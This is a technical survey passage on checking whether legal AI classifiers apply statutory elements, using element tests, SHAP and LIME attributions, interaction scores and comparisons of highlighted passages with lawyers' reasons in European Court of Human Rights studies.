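Steging and colleagues next varied the number of training cases from 10 to 40,000. More data improved every score for both kinds of training, but the network trained on tailored data did better throughout. Its lead was largest with small datasets, which are typical of research on AI and law. Retraining also helped networks that did badly on ordinary cases, so a developer doesn't need to wait for a good overall score before starting the element tests.

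Steging and colleagues created inconsistent cases by reversing a share of the facts at random and leaving the outcomes unchanged. Tailored training improved results on ordinary cases when fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong, and on the element test sets up to about 40%. At 50%, the facts carry no information, and all the scores collapsed. The researchers note that datasets with more than 30% of their facts wrong are uncommon, since this would mean about ten wrong facts in every case.

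That threshold is weak evidence about mistakes in outcomes, such as the frequent errors in benefit decisions that Bench-Capon cites. Steging and colleagues accept that changing the outcomes, or groups of related facts, would have been more realistic. Tailored data may be especially vulnerable to mistakes. If a case fails on four issues and one wrong fact makes it pass one of them, "no violation" is still the right outcome. But if it fails on only one issue, the same mistake produces a case that meets every condition for a violation and is still labelled "no violation". This may be why the advantage of tailored data disappears as errors accumulate.

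To simulate missing facts, they replaced a share of the values with 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Scores fell as more facts went missing, but tailored training kept its lead until no facts were left. They removed facts at random, but say that in practice a file should lack only facts that do not matter. A real file may also lack a fact because a party could not prove it. The law often has a rule for that situation, such as a burden of proof, which a value of 0.5 does not express.

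### What the tests require and what they leave out

Bench-Capon had already concluded that whoever builds the tests must first know the elements. In all these experiments, a known rule generated the cases, and Steging and colleagues concede that a program containing that rule would have outperformed their networks. An agency that could write down every condition of a benefit would have little reason to train a network on it. The tests are more useful when a statute mixes precise elements with vague ones. A checker can test an age limit exactly even if the same statute also requires "reasonable" conduct, as long as she can find cases in which the conduct was plainly reasonable.

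Retraining is harder to justify for such a statute. A tailored training set needs outcomes for cases no court has decided, and the developer can supply them only from their own reading of the law. If that reading is open to dispute, retraining replaces the courts' interpretation with the developer's.

The tests also need a separate input for each fact, which a classifier that reads judgments does not have. Testing such a classifier on fault would require rewriting a case so that the driver is no longer to blame and nothing else changes. This is difficult because courts describe fault throughout their account of an accident.

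Elements that share a fact, as unlawfulness and purpose do in Dutch tort law, are hard to isolate even in a table. If a checker changes the breach of a statutory duty from no to yes in a case where the duty had a different purpose, she makes the act unlawful but also defeats the claim. Steging and colleagues avoided this by leaving such cases out of the unlawfulness set, so the set cannot be used to test how a network handles them. They did not build a separate test for the purpose element, which would cover those cases.

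The procedure does not test whether a network relies on irrelevant facts. If a network favours "registered" claimants, it will make some unexplained errors on an element test set with random values for registration, but the results will not identify the cause. A checker who already suspects registration can add pairs of cases that differ only in that fact. With 52 irrelevant facts, she could test each one separately but not every combination.

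A more basic objection is that the test cases may almost never occur. If hardly any 20-year-olds claim a pensioner's benefit, a network that fails on such claims may harm nobody. The researchers differ on what real claims look like. Rijsbosch assumes that they resemble the ordinary data, in which most failed claims fail for several reasons. In 2021, Steging and colleagues wrote that officials typically refuse a benefit because of a single condition. When they later described the data, they wrote only that spreading failures evenly over the conditions may not be realistic. None of them cites figures from actual claims.

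One reply is that disputed cases often depend on a single element. A claimant who fails on four conditions has little reason to appeal. When two drivers go to court over a dented door, they usually agree about the damage and its cause and argue only about fault. A classifier used in litigation will therefore receive many cases like those in an element test set, even if such cases are rare among all the accidents that insurers settle. The reply is weaker for a system that processes every application, because most applications are undisputed.

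The replication gives a rough idea of how common such cases would have to be. With 2,400 training cases, tailored training lowered the accuracy of the network with one hidden layer by about 2.8 percentage points on ordinary claims and raised it by about 18 points on claims that fail only once. The retrained network would therefore make fewer mistakes overall if more than about one claim in seven came from a group like the single-failure test set. With 50,000 cases, the break-even point falls to about one in 110. Neither figure accounts for whom the mistakes affect, and an agency might reasonably accept more wrong payments to avoid refusing people who are entitled to the money.

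## Measuring the influence of each fact, from 2021

An element test shows whether a classifier applies an element, but not which facts led to a wrong output. Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to the model's output in a particular case. Two widely used methods are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In 2021, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried both on their welfare-benefit networks to see whether the scores would reveal the mismatches that the element tests had found.

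### Dividing an output among the facts

SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts of a case, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. Let F be the set of all the facts, and let v(S) be the average output when the facts in S keep their values from the case and the other facts vary. The score of fact i is:

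φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out fact i. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the average output when we reveal i after the facts in S. A fact's score is therefore the average change it makes over all the orders in which we could reveal the facts.

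With two facts, we can do this by hand. Suppose that a model outputs 1 for theft if the property is worth at least £50 and the taker intends to keep it, and 0 otherwise. Each fact is true in half of all cases, independently of the other. A neighbour takes a £200 mower and means to keep it:

| Facts revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Value only | 0.5 |
| Intention only | 0.5 |
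| Both | 1 |

If we reveal the value first, the average rises by 0.25, and if we reveal it second, by 0.5. The value's score is the mean of these, 0.375, and intention scores the same. The two scores add up to 0.75, the difference between the output (1) and the average (0.25). If the neighbour means to return the mower on Sunday, the value scores 0.125 and the intention −0.375. The value still counts slightly towards theft, although the output is now 0.

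Lundberg and Lee showed that only these scores have three properties: they add up to the output, a missing fact gets 0, and a fact's score never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much in every context. But the result takes v(S) as given, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of v(S) also matters.

For someone looking for stand-ins, this choice can decide what she sees. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) describe the two main options in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. The observational version averages over cases that share the revealed facts. The interventional version fixes the revealed facts and draws the others as if they were unrelated. Suppose a theft model looks only at whether the accused kept the goods for more than a week, and suppose that in the data exactly those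 people intended to keep them. If this describes half the cases, the two versions give these scores in a case where both facts hold (the calculation is not from the paper):

| Fact | Observational score | Interventional score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the goods for more than a week | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Intended to keep them | 0.25 | 0 |

The observational version gives intention half the credit even though the model never uses it, so it hides the mismatch. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the interventional version is more common in practice because it is easier to compute.

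Exact scores require averaging over every subset of the facts, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains. The welfare benefit's 64 facts have about 18 quintillion subsets, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

### Fitting a simple formula around one case

LIME creates variants of a case by switching off some of its facts, and runs the classifier on each variant. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, giving more importance to the variants closest to the original case. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that the weights in this sum serve as the scores.

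Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful formula of this kind if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. A formula that fits one case well may also be wrong for other cases. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME weights the variants by a heuristic, so its scores may lack some of the three properties above.

Attribution can find a shortcut that nobody suspected. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host", a shortcut that an element test would have missed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

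### Comparing a ranking with the statute

To describe a whole model, users commonly average the size of each fact's SHAP score over many cases, ignoring the sign so that scores for and against an outcome don't cancel out. A checker can then rank the facts by these averages. If the model applies the statute, the facts in the statute should be near the top and the others near the bottom.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij measured the influence of each fact on networks trained on four training sets, which contained either 2,400 or 50,000 cases, either ordinary or tailored. They computed SHAP scores for 500 ordinary test cases. LIME has no method for combining its scores, so they examined ten LIME explanations for each combination of network and training set, 120 in all. These did not contradict the SHAP results.

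After the network with one hidden layer was trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, most of the relevant facts ranked high. This was a useful result, since 52 of the 64 facts were noise. But sex and patient type did not make the top 20, and distance scored about the same as the noise facts. The ranking therefore showed that the network had not learned the distance condition. Tailored training on the same number of cases raised the ranking of all the relevant facts except sex, which stayed relatively low.

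Sex decides so few claims that it would have little influence on average even in a model that applied the statute perfectly, so its low score is not evidence of a mismatch. Expecting relevant facts to score high is therefore only a rough standard. Where the statute can be written as a program, someone checking the classifier could compute SHAP scores for that program and compare the two rankings.

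After the network was trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, the ranking looked right: 11 of the 12 relevant facts scored high, including distance and patient type, and the noise facts scored lower than before. Yet this network had scored only 64% on the element test for distance, which shows that a network can use the right facts in the wrong way. Steging and colleagues conclude that the scores can reveal faulty decision logic but cannot guarantee that the logic is sound.

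They also print the scores for one claim that this network correctly granted. The claimant was an 84-year-old woman who had missed the first of her five contributions and whose husband was an out-patient 74 miles away. The missed contribution was the only fact with a noticeable negative score. Even a perfect model would give it a negative score, because a claimant who has missed a contribution is less likely to qualify than one who has not. The score is therefore not evidence of an error, even though four contributions are enough.

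Distance and patient type had little influence on the network's prediction for her claim, although both ranked high over the 500 cases. Her claim meets the distance condition, so both facts should have had noticeably positive scores if the network had learned that condition. One claim is weak evidence, but the low scores are a sign of the mismatch that is missing from the ranking.

### A rule and its reverse

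A small example, not taken from these papers, shows why the ranking can look right when the rule is wrong. It reduces the distance condition to two yes-or-no facts, whether the hospital is near and whether the patient is an in-patient. The condition holds for in-patients when the hospital is near and for out-patients when it is far. Each fact is true half the time, independently of the other.

Take a claimant whose husband is an in-patient nearby. The average output is 0.5 before we reveal anything. If we reveal only that the hospital is near, the average is still 0.5, because the patient may be of either type. If we reveal only the patient type, it is 0.5 again. With both facts known, the output is 1. Whichever fact we reveal first changes nothing and whichever comes second adds 0.5, so each fact scores:

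½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

The scores are the same for a distant out-patient. In the other two combinations, the output is 0 and each fact scores −0.25. Each fact's absolute score is 0.25 in all four combinations, so the average absolute score is also 0.25 for both facts.

Now suppose a model has learned the reverse and grants the claim only when the facts *disagree*. Every score changes sign but keeps the same size, so the averages are again 0.25 and 0.25. A ranking based on these averages cannot distinguish a model that applies the condition from one that gets every case wrong.

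A model can learn a reversed rule if its training data are systematically wrong. In *The XAI paradox*, Steging, Schomaker and Verheij trained decision trees and neural networks to recognise whether a list contained an odd number of ones. When they flipped one value in every training case and kept the original answers, the systems learned to recognise lists with an even number of ones instead. An agency that coded in-patients as out-patients in its old files, but not in its new ones, would create the same problem.

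The signed scores for single cases do reveal the reversal. For the near in-patient, both facts score +0.25 under the correct rule and −0.25 under the reverse. In this example the sign only repeats the output, which a checker could read directly. The sign is more informative when another condition decides the case. Suppose the claimant must also be married to the patient, which is true half the time, and this claimant is not. The output of both models is a refusal, but nearness and patient type each score about +0.04 in the correct model and −0.04 in the reversed one.

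To use the signs, a checker has to group the cases by what the statute requires. For example, she could average the signed scores for near in-patients and distant in-patients separately. An average over all the cases would be 0 for either model. Most published rankings leave out the sign. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that the common format is still a ranking by size, without a summary of direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability.

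LIME's scores for the near in-patient depend on how much importance it gives each version of the claim. Suppose its variants reverse one or both facts. If all four versions, including the original, count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives both facts a score of 0. If each reversal halves a version's importance, each fact scores one third. Ribeiro and colleagues warned about this kind of non-linear behaviour.

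### Scoring facts together

Unlike Bench-Capon's inverted network, SHAP attributes influence to both distance and patient type, but it does not show that this influence comes from their combination. To see that, a checker needs a score for the pair.

An interaction is the part of an output that is due to several facts together and to none of them alone. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) define it for a set of facts S as an alternating sum over all the subsets T of S:

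I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For two facts, this becomes:

I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The formula starts with the output when both facts are known and subtracts, for each fact, the average output when only that fact is known. This subtracts the starting average twice, so the last term adds it back once. For the near in-patient, the result is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. Each fact alone contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the whole difference from the average is an interaction. A derivation in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) implies that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the facts involved, which is why each fact received 0.25, half of 0.5.

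The next table, also calculated for this example, adds two other rules that a model might learn from the same facts. The last column shows the share of the four combinations for which each rule gives the same result as the statute.

| Claim succeeds if | Average size of each fact's score | Each fact's score, near in-patient | Interaction, near in-patient | Correct on element test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
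| The facts agree (the statute) | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 100% |
| The facts disagree | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0% |
| The hospital is near and the patient is an in-patient | 0.25 | +0.375 | +0.25 | 75% |
| The hospital is near or the patient is an in-patient | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.25 | 25% |

All ten rules that use both facts, including these four, have the same average scores. The interaction for this one claim is different under each of the four rules, but the checker must keep its sign too. If the checker averaged the sizes of the interactions over all claims, the statute and its reverse would both get 0.5, while "and" and "or" would both get 0.25.

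With more than two facts, researchers can combine interactions into an index in several ways, each with different mathematical properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the choice should depend on the user's goal. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) finds that several popular indices give the same result for a simple model with two inputs.

The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of facts. The 64 facts of the welfare benefit form 2,016 pairs, 41,664 groups of three and about 7.6 million groups of five. Each group needs its own set of averages, and every average takes many runs of the model. Measuring only pairs would miss part of the effect of the contributions condition, which depends on five facts at once.

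A checker who already knows that the statute links distance and patient type can avoid this search. She can hold the other facts at values that satisfy the statute, so that the formula needs the model's outputs for only four claims. Those four claims are an element test, and comparing their outputs with the statute is simpler than computing an interaction from them. Interactions are more useful for finding combinations that the statute does not mention, such as when a model penalises unregistered claimants only if they are men. Researchers have also measured interactions in language models that read legal texts, where it is less obvious which inputs are linked.

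### Regrouped facts, hidden influence and retraining

A fact's score can change even when it is computed correctly and the model stays the same. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a classifier fixed and changed only how they presented its inputs to SHAP. In one prediction about a person's income, age was the most important fact when SHAP received the exact age, but only the fifth most important when it received one of 12 age ranges. Age's rank moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White people with either Black or Asian people in one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly 0.

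Hwang and colleagues show that a company could use such groupings to hide its model's reliance on a protected characteristic without retraining the model. A regulator should therefore compute the scores itself, from the inputs in their original form, instead of accepting the developer's ranking.

A low score can also be misleading without any regrouping. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP score is 0 for every case in the data. This can happen because the interventional version of SHAP runs the model on combinations of facts that never occur, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's real influence. The researchers designed their function to do this, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces the same result. But a developer who wanted to hide the use of ethnicity might also design a model this way.

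The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that every fact varies independently of the others. If a fact's average score is small on the shuffled data, removing the fact provably has little effect on the predictions. A high score is less informative, because shuffling produces claims that could never occur, and the model may use the fact only in those.

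In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue that the standard definition of v(S) is itself flawed. In one of their examples, a model outputs 1 whenever fact A holds. Otherwise, it outputs 1.5 if fact B holds and −0.5 if not. When both facts hold, A alone guarantees the output of 1, yet A scores 0 and B scores 0.25. A scores 0 because revealing it first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, but revealing it after B lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

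Whether this is a flaw depends on what the checker wants to know. B makes no difference once we know that A holds, but the model uses B in other cases, and SHAP compares this case with those. The scores would mislead someone asking which facts were enough for this outcome. For that question, Létoffé and colleagues propose a different v(S), which is 1 if the facts in S guarantee the outcome and 0 otherwise. This answers their objection, but in the distance example it would give both facts 0.5 in every claim, whether the model had learned the correct rule or its reverse, so the scores would lose the sign that exposed the reversed rule.

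They also compared the rankings from the two definitions on 11 datasets and report "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap between the tops of the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers.

Retraining is another source of variation. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Because the two facts carry much of the same information, the random choices made in training may determine which one the model relies on. If the model is trained 20 times on the same data, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of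 77 public datasets. They argue that no ranking of correlated facts can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every fact in order.

This is a smaller problem for someone checking one classifier than for someone using one to study the world. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, and the checker wants to know about the model that will decide the claims. If that model relies on how long the accused kept the goods, it does not matter to her that another training run might have produced a model that relied on intention.

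The proposed remedies suit her less well because they describe what a training method tends to produce. Caraker and colleagues average the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and report a tie when two facts are interchangeable, but that average may not be true of the model in use. *RoSHAP* (2026) repeatedly resamples the data and refits the model to estimate how much each score varies. An agency that retrains its classifier every year would do better to repeat the check each time, because last year's scores may not apply to the new model even if its accuracy is unchanged.

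## Comparing highlighted passages with lawyers' reasons, 2021 to 2026

SHAP and LIME can score the words of a judgment as well as the columns of a table, but a checker learns little from a score for the word "mower". The facts that satisfy an element take up a sentence or a paragraph, such as an account of who owned the mower or what the neighbour meant to do with it. Researchers who check text classifiers therefore compare passages. A program marks the passages the model relied on, a lawyer marks those that bear on the legal outcome, and the researchers measure how well the two sets match.

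The program can add up word scores from a method like SHAP, or search for short passages that give the same output as the whole text. It can also use the model's attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each word or sentence contributes to later steps of the calculation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives each statutory provision its own attention weights over the sentences of a case. If the model predicts that a provision applies, the sentences with the largest weights for that provision serve as the explanation.

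One case concerns bank officers who allegedly added a false clause to the minutes of a meeting. Section 465 of the Indian Penal Code punishes any forgery. Section 467 covers only certain forged documents, such as wills and securities, so it does not apply to the minutes. Highlighting the sentence about the false clause would make sense for either section, so the highlight cannot show whether the model gave any weight to the kind of document.

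Highlights show which passages the model relied on but not how it used them. A theft model with a threshold of £80 would highlight "a jacket worth £60", and so would a model with the correct threshold of £50. Exceptions are even harder to check with highlights. If a judgment never mentions a belief in a legal right, that omission is part of the reason for convicting, but there is no text to highlight. Highlights are better suited to finding elements that the model ignores and shortcuts that it uses.

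### Measuring the overlap

Suppose that a theft judgment has ten paragraphs and a lawyer marks four of them. The program ranks all ten by their influence on the model, and the checker takes the top four, so that both highlights have the same length. If two of those four are also among the lawyer's, the score is 50%. This measure is precision@Oracle, where k is the number of paragraphs that the lawyer marked:

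precision@Oracle = (lawyer's paragraphs among the program's top k) ÷ k

A random choice of four paragraphs would score 40% on average, so 50% is a poor result here. This average always equals the share of paragraphs the lawyer marked.

For highlights made of single words, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words that both highlights include or both leave out, and pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Two people who each mark a random tenth of a text have a kappa of about 0, even though they agree on about 82% of its words.

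Both measures use the lawyer's marks as the standard, so they test plausibility, which is how well the program's highlights match a lawyer's reasons. Drawing conclusions about the model also requires evidence that the highlights are faithful, meaning that they show what the model relied on.

### Removing the highlight, or everything else

The two usual tests of faithfulness edit the text and run the model again. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction changes when the highlight is gone. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction survives when only the highlight is left. Here is an invented example:

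| Text given to the model | Probability of "theft" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole judgment | 0.90 | None |
| Blank text | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Highlight only | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Judgment without the highlight | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The probability falls by 0.40 when the model is given a blank text, which contains no information. Keeping only the highlight prevents 0.30 of that drop, so its normalised sufficiency is 0.75. Removing the highlight lowers the probability by 0.20, so its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.50. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) uses equivalent formulas, which count any rise in probability as a drop of 0.

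A faithful highlight can score low. If the judgment states the neighbour's intention twice, deleting one statement may not change the model's output. The same can happen with elements joined by "or". When another person both owns and possesses the mower, the model can still correctly output "theft" without the sentence about ownership. A high score can also be uninformative, because a highlight that covers the whole judgment scores 1 on both tests.

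A more serious problem is that deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, which may itself affect the model's output. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested four language models on non-legal texts in which people had marked the important words. One model, ModernBERT, on average gave the correct label a higher probability when it received only the marked words than when it received the full text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how the rest of the text interacts with the highlight, and is a poor measure of how informative the highlight is by itself.

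Part of the evidence is that, for most of the models, predictions were more often correct in texts where removing the unmarked words most lowered the probability of the correct label. The measure itself produces some of this pattern, because that probability can fall far only if it started high, in which case the original prediction was usually correct.

### Shortcuts in the Strasbourg judgments

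In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) made this comparison on about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their model had to predict which articles the applicant accused the state of violating and select the paragraphs of the facts that justified the prediction. They compared its selections with the paragraphs that the Court itself cited and, in 50 test cases, with paragraphs marked by a legal expert. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that the overlap with the expert's marks was limited.

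T.Y.S.S and colleagues then looked for what such models were using instead. In one dataset, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible applications labelled as non-violations. Nearly all of them opened with a formulaic sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other judgments, that information comes in a separate section that the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" therefore predicted the outcome, although having a lawyer is no reason to reject a complaint. Leaving out that section also made the paragraph numbers start higher in the other judgments, so the numbers predicted the outcome too.

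Two simple edits confirmed that the models relied on these shortcuts. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the original model's F1-score fell from 81 to 51. When they inserted "represented" into a case that the model had classified as a violation, the prediction flipped. (The paper says at one point that the word goes with the "positive class", but its own explanation and this edit both link it to non-violation.)

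To find more shortcuts, the researchers trained small decision trees on word counts, collected the words the trees used, deleted them and repeated the process. An expert on the Court sorted the resulting list into legally meaningful words and spurious ones. The researchers then attached a second classifier to the network and trained it to detect the spurious words from the network's internal numbers. They trained the network to predict the outcome while making the second classifier fail. They did the same for the length of the facts and the identity of the accused state.

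The table gives precision@Oracle as a percentage, with standard errors of about three points.

| Prediction task | Random choice | Original model | Without paragraph numbers | All shortcuts countered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Articles alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, allegations known | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

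The paragraphs the original model highlighted matched the expert's choices barely better than randomly chosen paragraphs did. Countering all the shortcuts improved the match, and the gain over removing only the paragraph numbers was statistically significant in three of the four tasks. The prediction scores stayed within two points of the original model's.

The last two rows are hard to interpret because they use the expert's marks from 2021, which show where the facts point to an *alleged* violation. T.Y.S.S and colleagues assumed that the same paragraphs would matter to whether a violation occurred. But an applicant may allege that a fair trial was unfair, and a model that correctly relied on the paragraphs refuting the complaint would get a low score.

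### How far two lawyers agree

A model cannot be expected to match lawyers more closely than they match one another, and T.Y.S.S and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how closely lawyers match. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) measured it in *From Dissonance to Insights*. Two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases. For each article the applicant relied on, they each predicted whether the Court had found a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This gave 76 pairs of highlights.

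The average kappa was 0.24, and scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4. An average case had 2,764 words, of which one lawyer marked 485 and the other 373. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, a kappa of 0.24 at those lengths means the lawyers marked about 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement came from the question the lawyers had to answer. Article 6 contains many separate rights, and the lawyers did not know which one the applicant had invoked. Agreement was lower for Article 6 (0.15) than for the other articles (0.26), and lower still for subsidiary complaints that the Court's database had omitted (0.09 against 0.28). It also fell as the number of paragraphs rose. Asking lawyers to mark the evidence for one element at a time might reduce the disagreement, since they would all be looking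 for the same thing.

Xu and colleagues also report, as a surprise, that the lawyers' highlights agreed more when they predicted different outcomes. They suggest, plausibly, that the lawyers chose the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, the paper also says that the variable had the value 1 when the predictions were the *same*. If that description is right, the highlights instead agreed more when the lawyers predicted the same outcome (0.34 against 0.23).

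The researchers then compared six models with each lawyer. The kappas were only 0.11 to 0.12 with one lawyer and 0.09 to 0.10 with the other (the paper appears to print them multiplied by 100). Giving three of the models the text of the article as well as the facts raised one F1-score from about 66 to 74 but changed the kappas by less than 0.01.

The models agreed with each lawyer about half as well as the lawyers agreed with each other, so disagreement between lawyers explains only part of the poor match. All the models' highlights came from one method, integrated gradients, which scores each word by how strongly the output responds to it as the program gradually turns a blank input into the actual text. The low kappas could be due to this method as well as to the models.

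### The 2026 expert study

Namazov and colleagues compared several extraction methods on one classifier and asked a lawyer to assess the highlights from two of them. They first built a new dataset, because they found that only 652 of the 3,549 cases labelled as non-violations in one widely used training set were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible. They trained their classifier, a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts, on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, and it reached an F1-score of 0.77.

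The first method, MaRC, gives each word a value between 0 and 1 and partly blanks out the words with low values. It adjusts the values until the highlighted text preserves the prediction and the remaining text does not, while keeping the highlight short and in connected stretches. The second, ISR, scores the words in seven ways, including LIME, attention weights and random numbers. For each case, it keeps the candidate highlight whose removal changes the output most.

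| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 with highlights only | F1 without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

A faithful highlight should score high in the first three columns and low in the last. Namazov and colleagues describe the faithfulness scores as strong, which is fair for MaRC but not for ISR, whose sufficiency is barely above that of random words. MaRC's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the method searches for highlights that do well on almost exactly what the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests measure. ISR searches only for highlights whose removal affects the classifier's output, which would explain why it does well only on comprehensiveness.

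The measures also rank the methods differently. Attention weights do no better than random words on the two normalised scores, yet the classifier performs almost as well when given only the words they highlight. In a further test, the researchers masked the same share of top-scoring words for every method and retrained the classifier on the masked texts. Attention weights did best, and ISR beat MaRC. Retraining trains the classifier on the kind of text it is tested on, but it also produces a different classifier from the one being checked.

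For the legal assessment, the researchers chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. Expert A, who knew the article and the outcome, read only the facts and marked the passages that supported a violation. Expert B then judged 30 documents, each containing only the highlights from Expert A, MaRC or ISR for one case. Expert B decided whether each document's highlights together supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one.

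The highlights from ISR failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC in seven. Many were broken phrases such as "stated that, based", or dates without events. In a case about an eviction in Moscow, Expert B dismissed ISR's 25 highlights as random words. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the order of events. Expert A's passages totalled 3,959 words or word fragments over the ten cases, and MaRC's highlights totalled 5,183, so too little highlighted text overall does not explain MaRC's failures.

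These verdicts depend on one lawyer. Four legal experts developed the guidelines over 12 pilot decisions, but only Expert B applied them to the 30 documents, so there is no measure of agreement between experts for the main result. Expert B could probably also tell which highlights came from a program, since in the printed examples those highlights are in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, while Expert A's have normal formatting.

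The paper does report agreement between experts for a discarded part of the evaluation. In an earlier version of the study, several experts judged each highlight on its own in five other cases. They found that 13 of MaRC's 159 highlights and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. The researchers dropped these judgments because a single highlight conveys very little about an outcome, even when the whole set is informative. They also dropped a question about whether the highlights were sufficient for someone who had read the entire decision.

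An expert needed about an hour per decision, so Namazov and colleagues tried three language models as substitutes for Expert B. The models' agreement with Expert B, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, with wide margins of error.

### Finding the cause of a poor match

When the passages highlighted for a model don't match lawyers' reasons, the model may be relying on the wrong facts, the extraction method may misidentify the facts the model uses, or lawyers may disagree about which facts matter. The studies give some evidence of all three, and each needs a separate test.

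| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyers differ | Two lawyers independently mark the same cases, one element at a time | They match each other no better than they match the program |
| The method misreports the model | Plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm by editing texts that the model uses it, then extract highlights | The highlights miss the shortcut |
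| The model uses the wrong facts | Change one fact in a case and nothing else | An irrelevant fact changes the output, or a decisive one does not |

When lawyers differ, a checker can still use the words on which they agree. In the average case from 2023, both lawyers would mark about 150 of the 2,764 words, and neither would mark about 2,060. If a model relies mainly on the words neither lawyer marked and ignores those both marked, it has a problem that disagreement between these two lawyers cannot explain.

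Researchers can test an extraction method by planting a shortcut in the data and checking whether the method finds it, much as Bench-Capon used an invented statute to test rule discovery. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, planted one in film reviews by ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then trained some models to depend less on the punctuation. The models' predictions on altered reviews clearly showed this change, but their SHAP scores did not, so a checker who relied on SHAP would have missed a real change in how the models decided.

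In the 2026 Strasbourg study, the broken fragments from ISR are weak evidence against the classifier because ISR has low sufficiency. MaRC's results are somewhat stronger evidence, but a method can find odd fragments that preserve a prediction without finding what the model normally relies on. An edit such as inserting "represented" avoids this doubt because it tests the model directly.

Highlights remain useful for deciding which edits to make. A checker would be unlikely to test the word "represented", for example, without some sign that it mattered to the classifier. When she wants to rewrite a fact that appears throughout a judgment, such as a driver's fault, highlights can also show her sentences she has overlooked.

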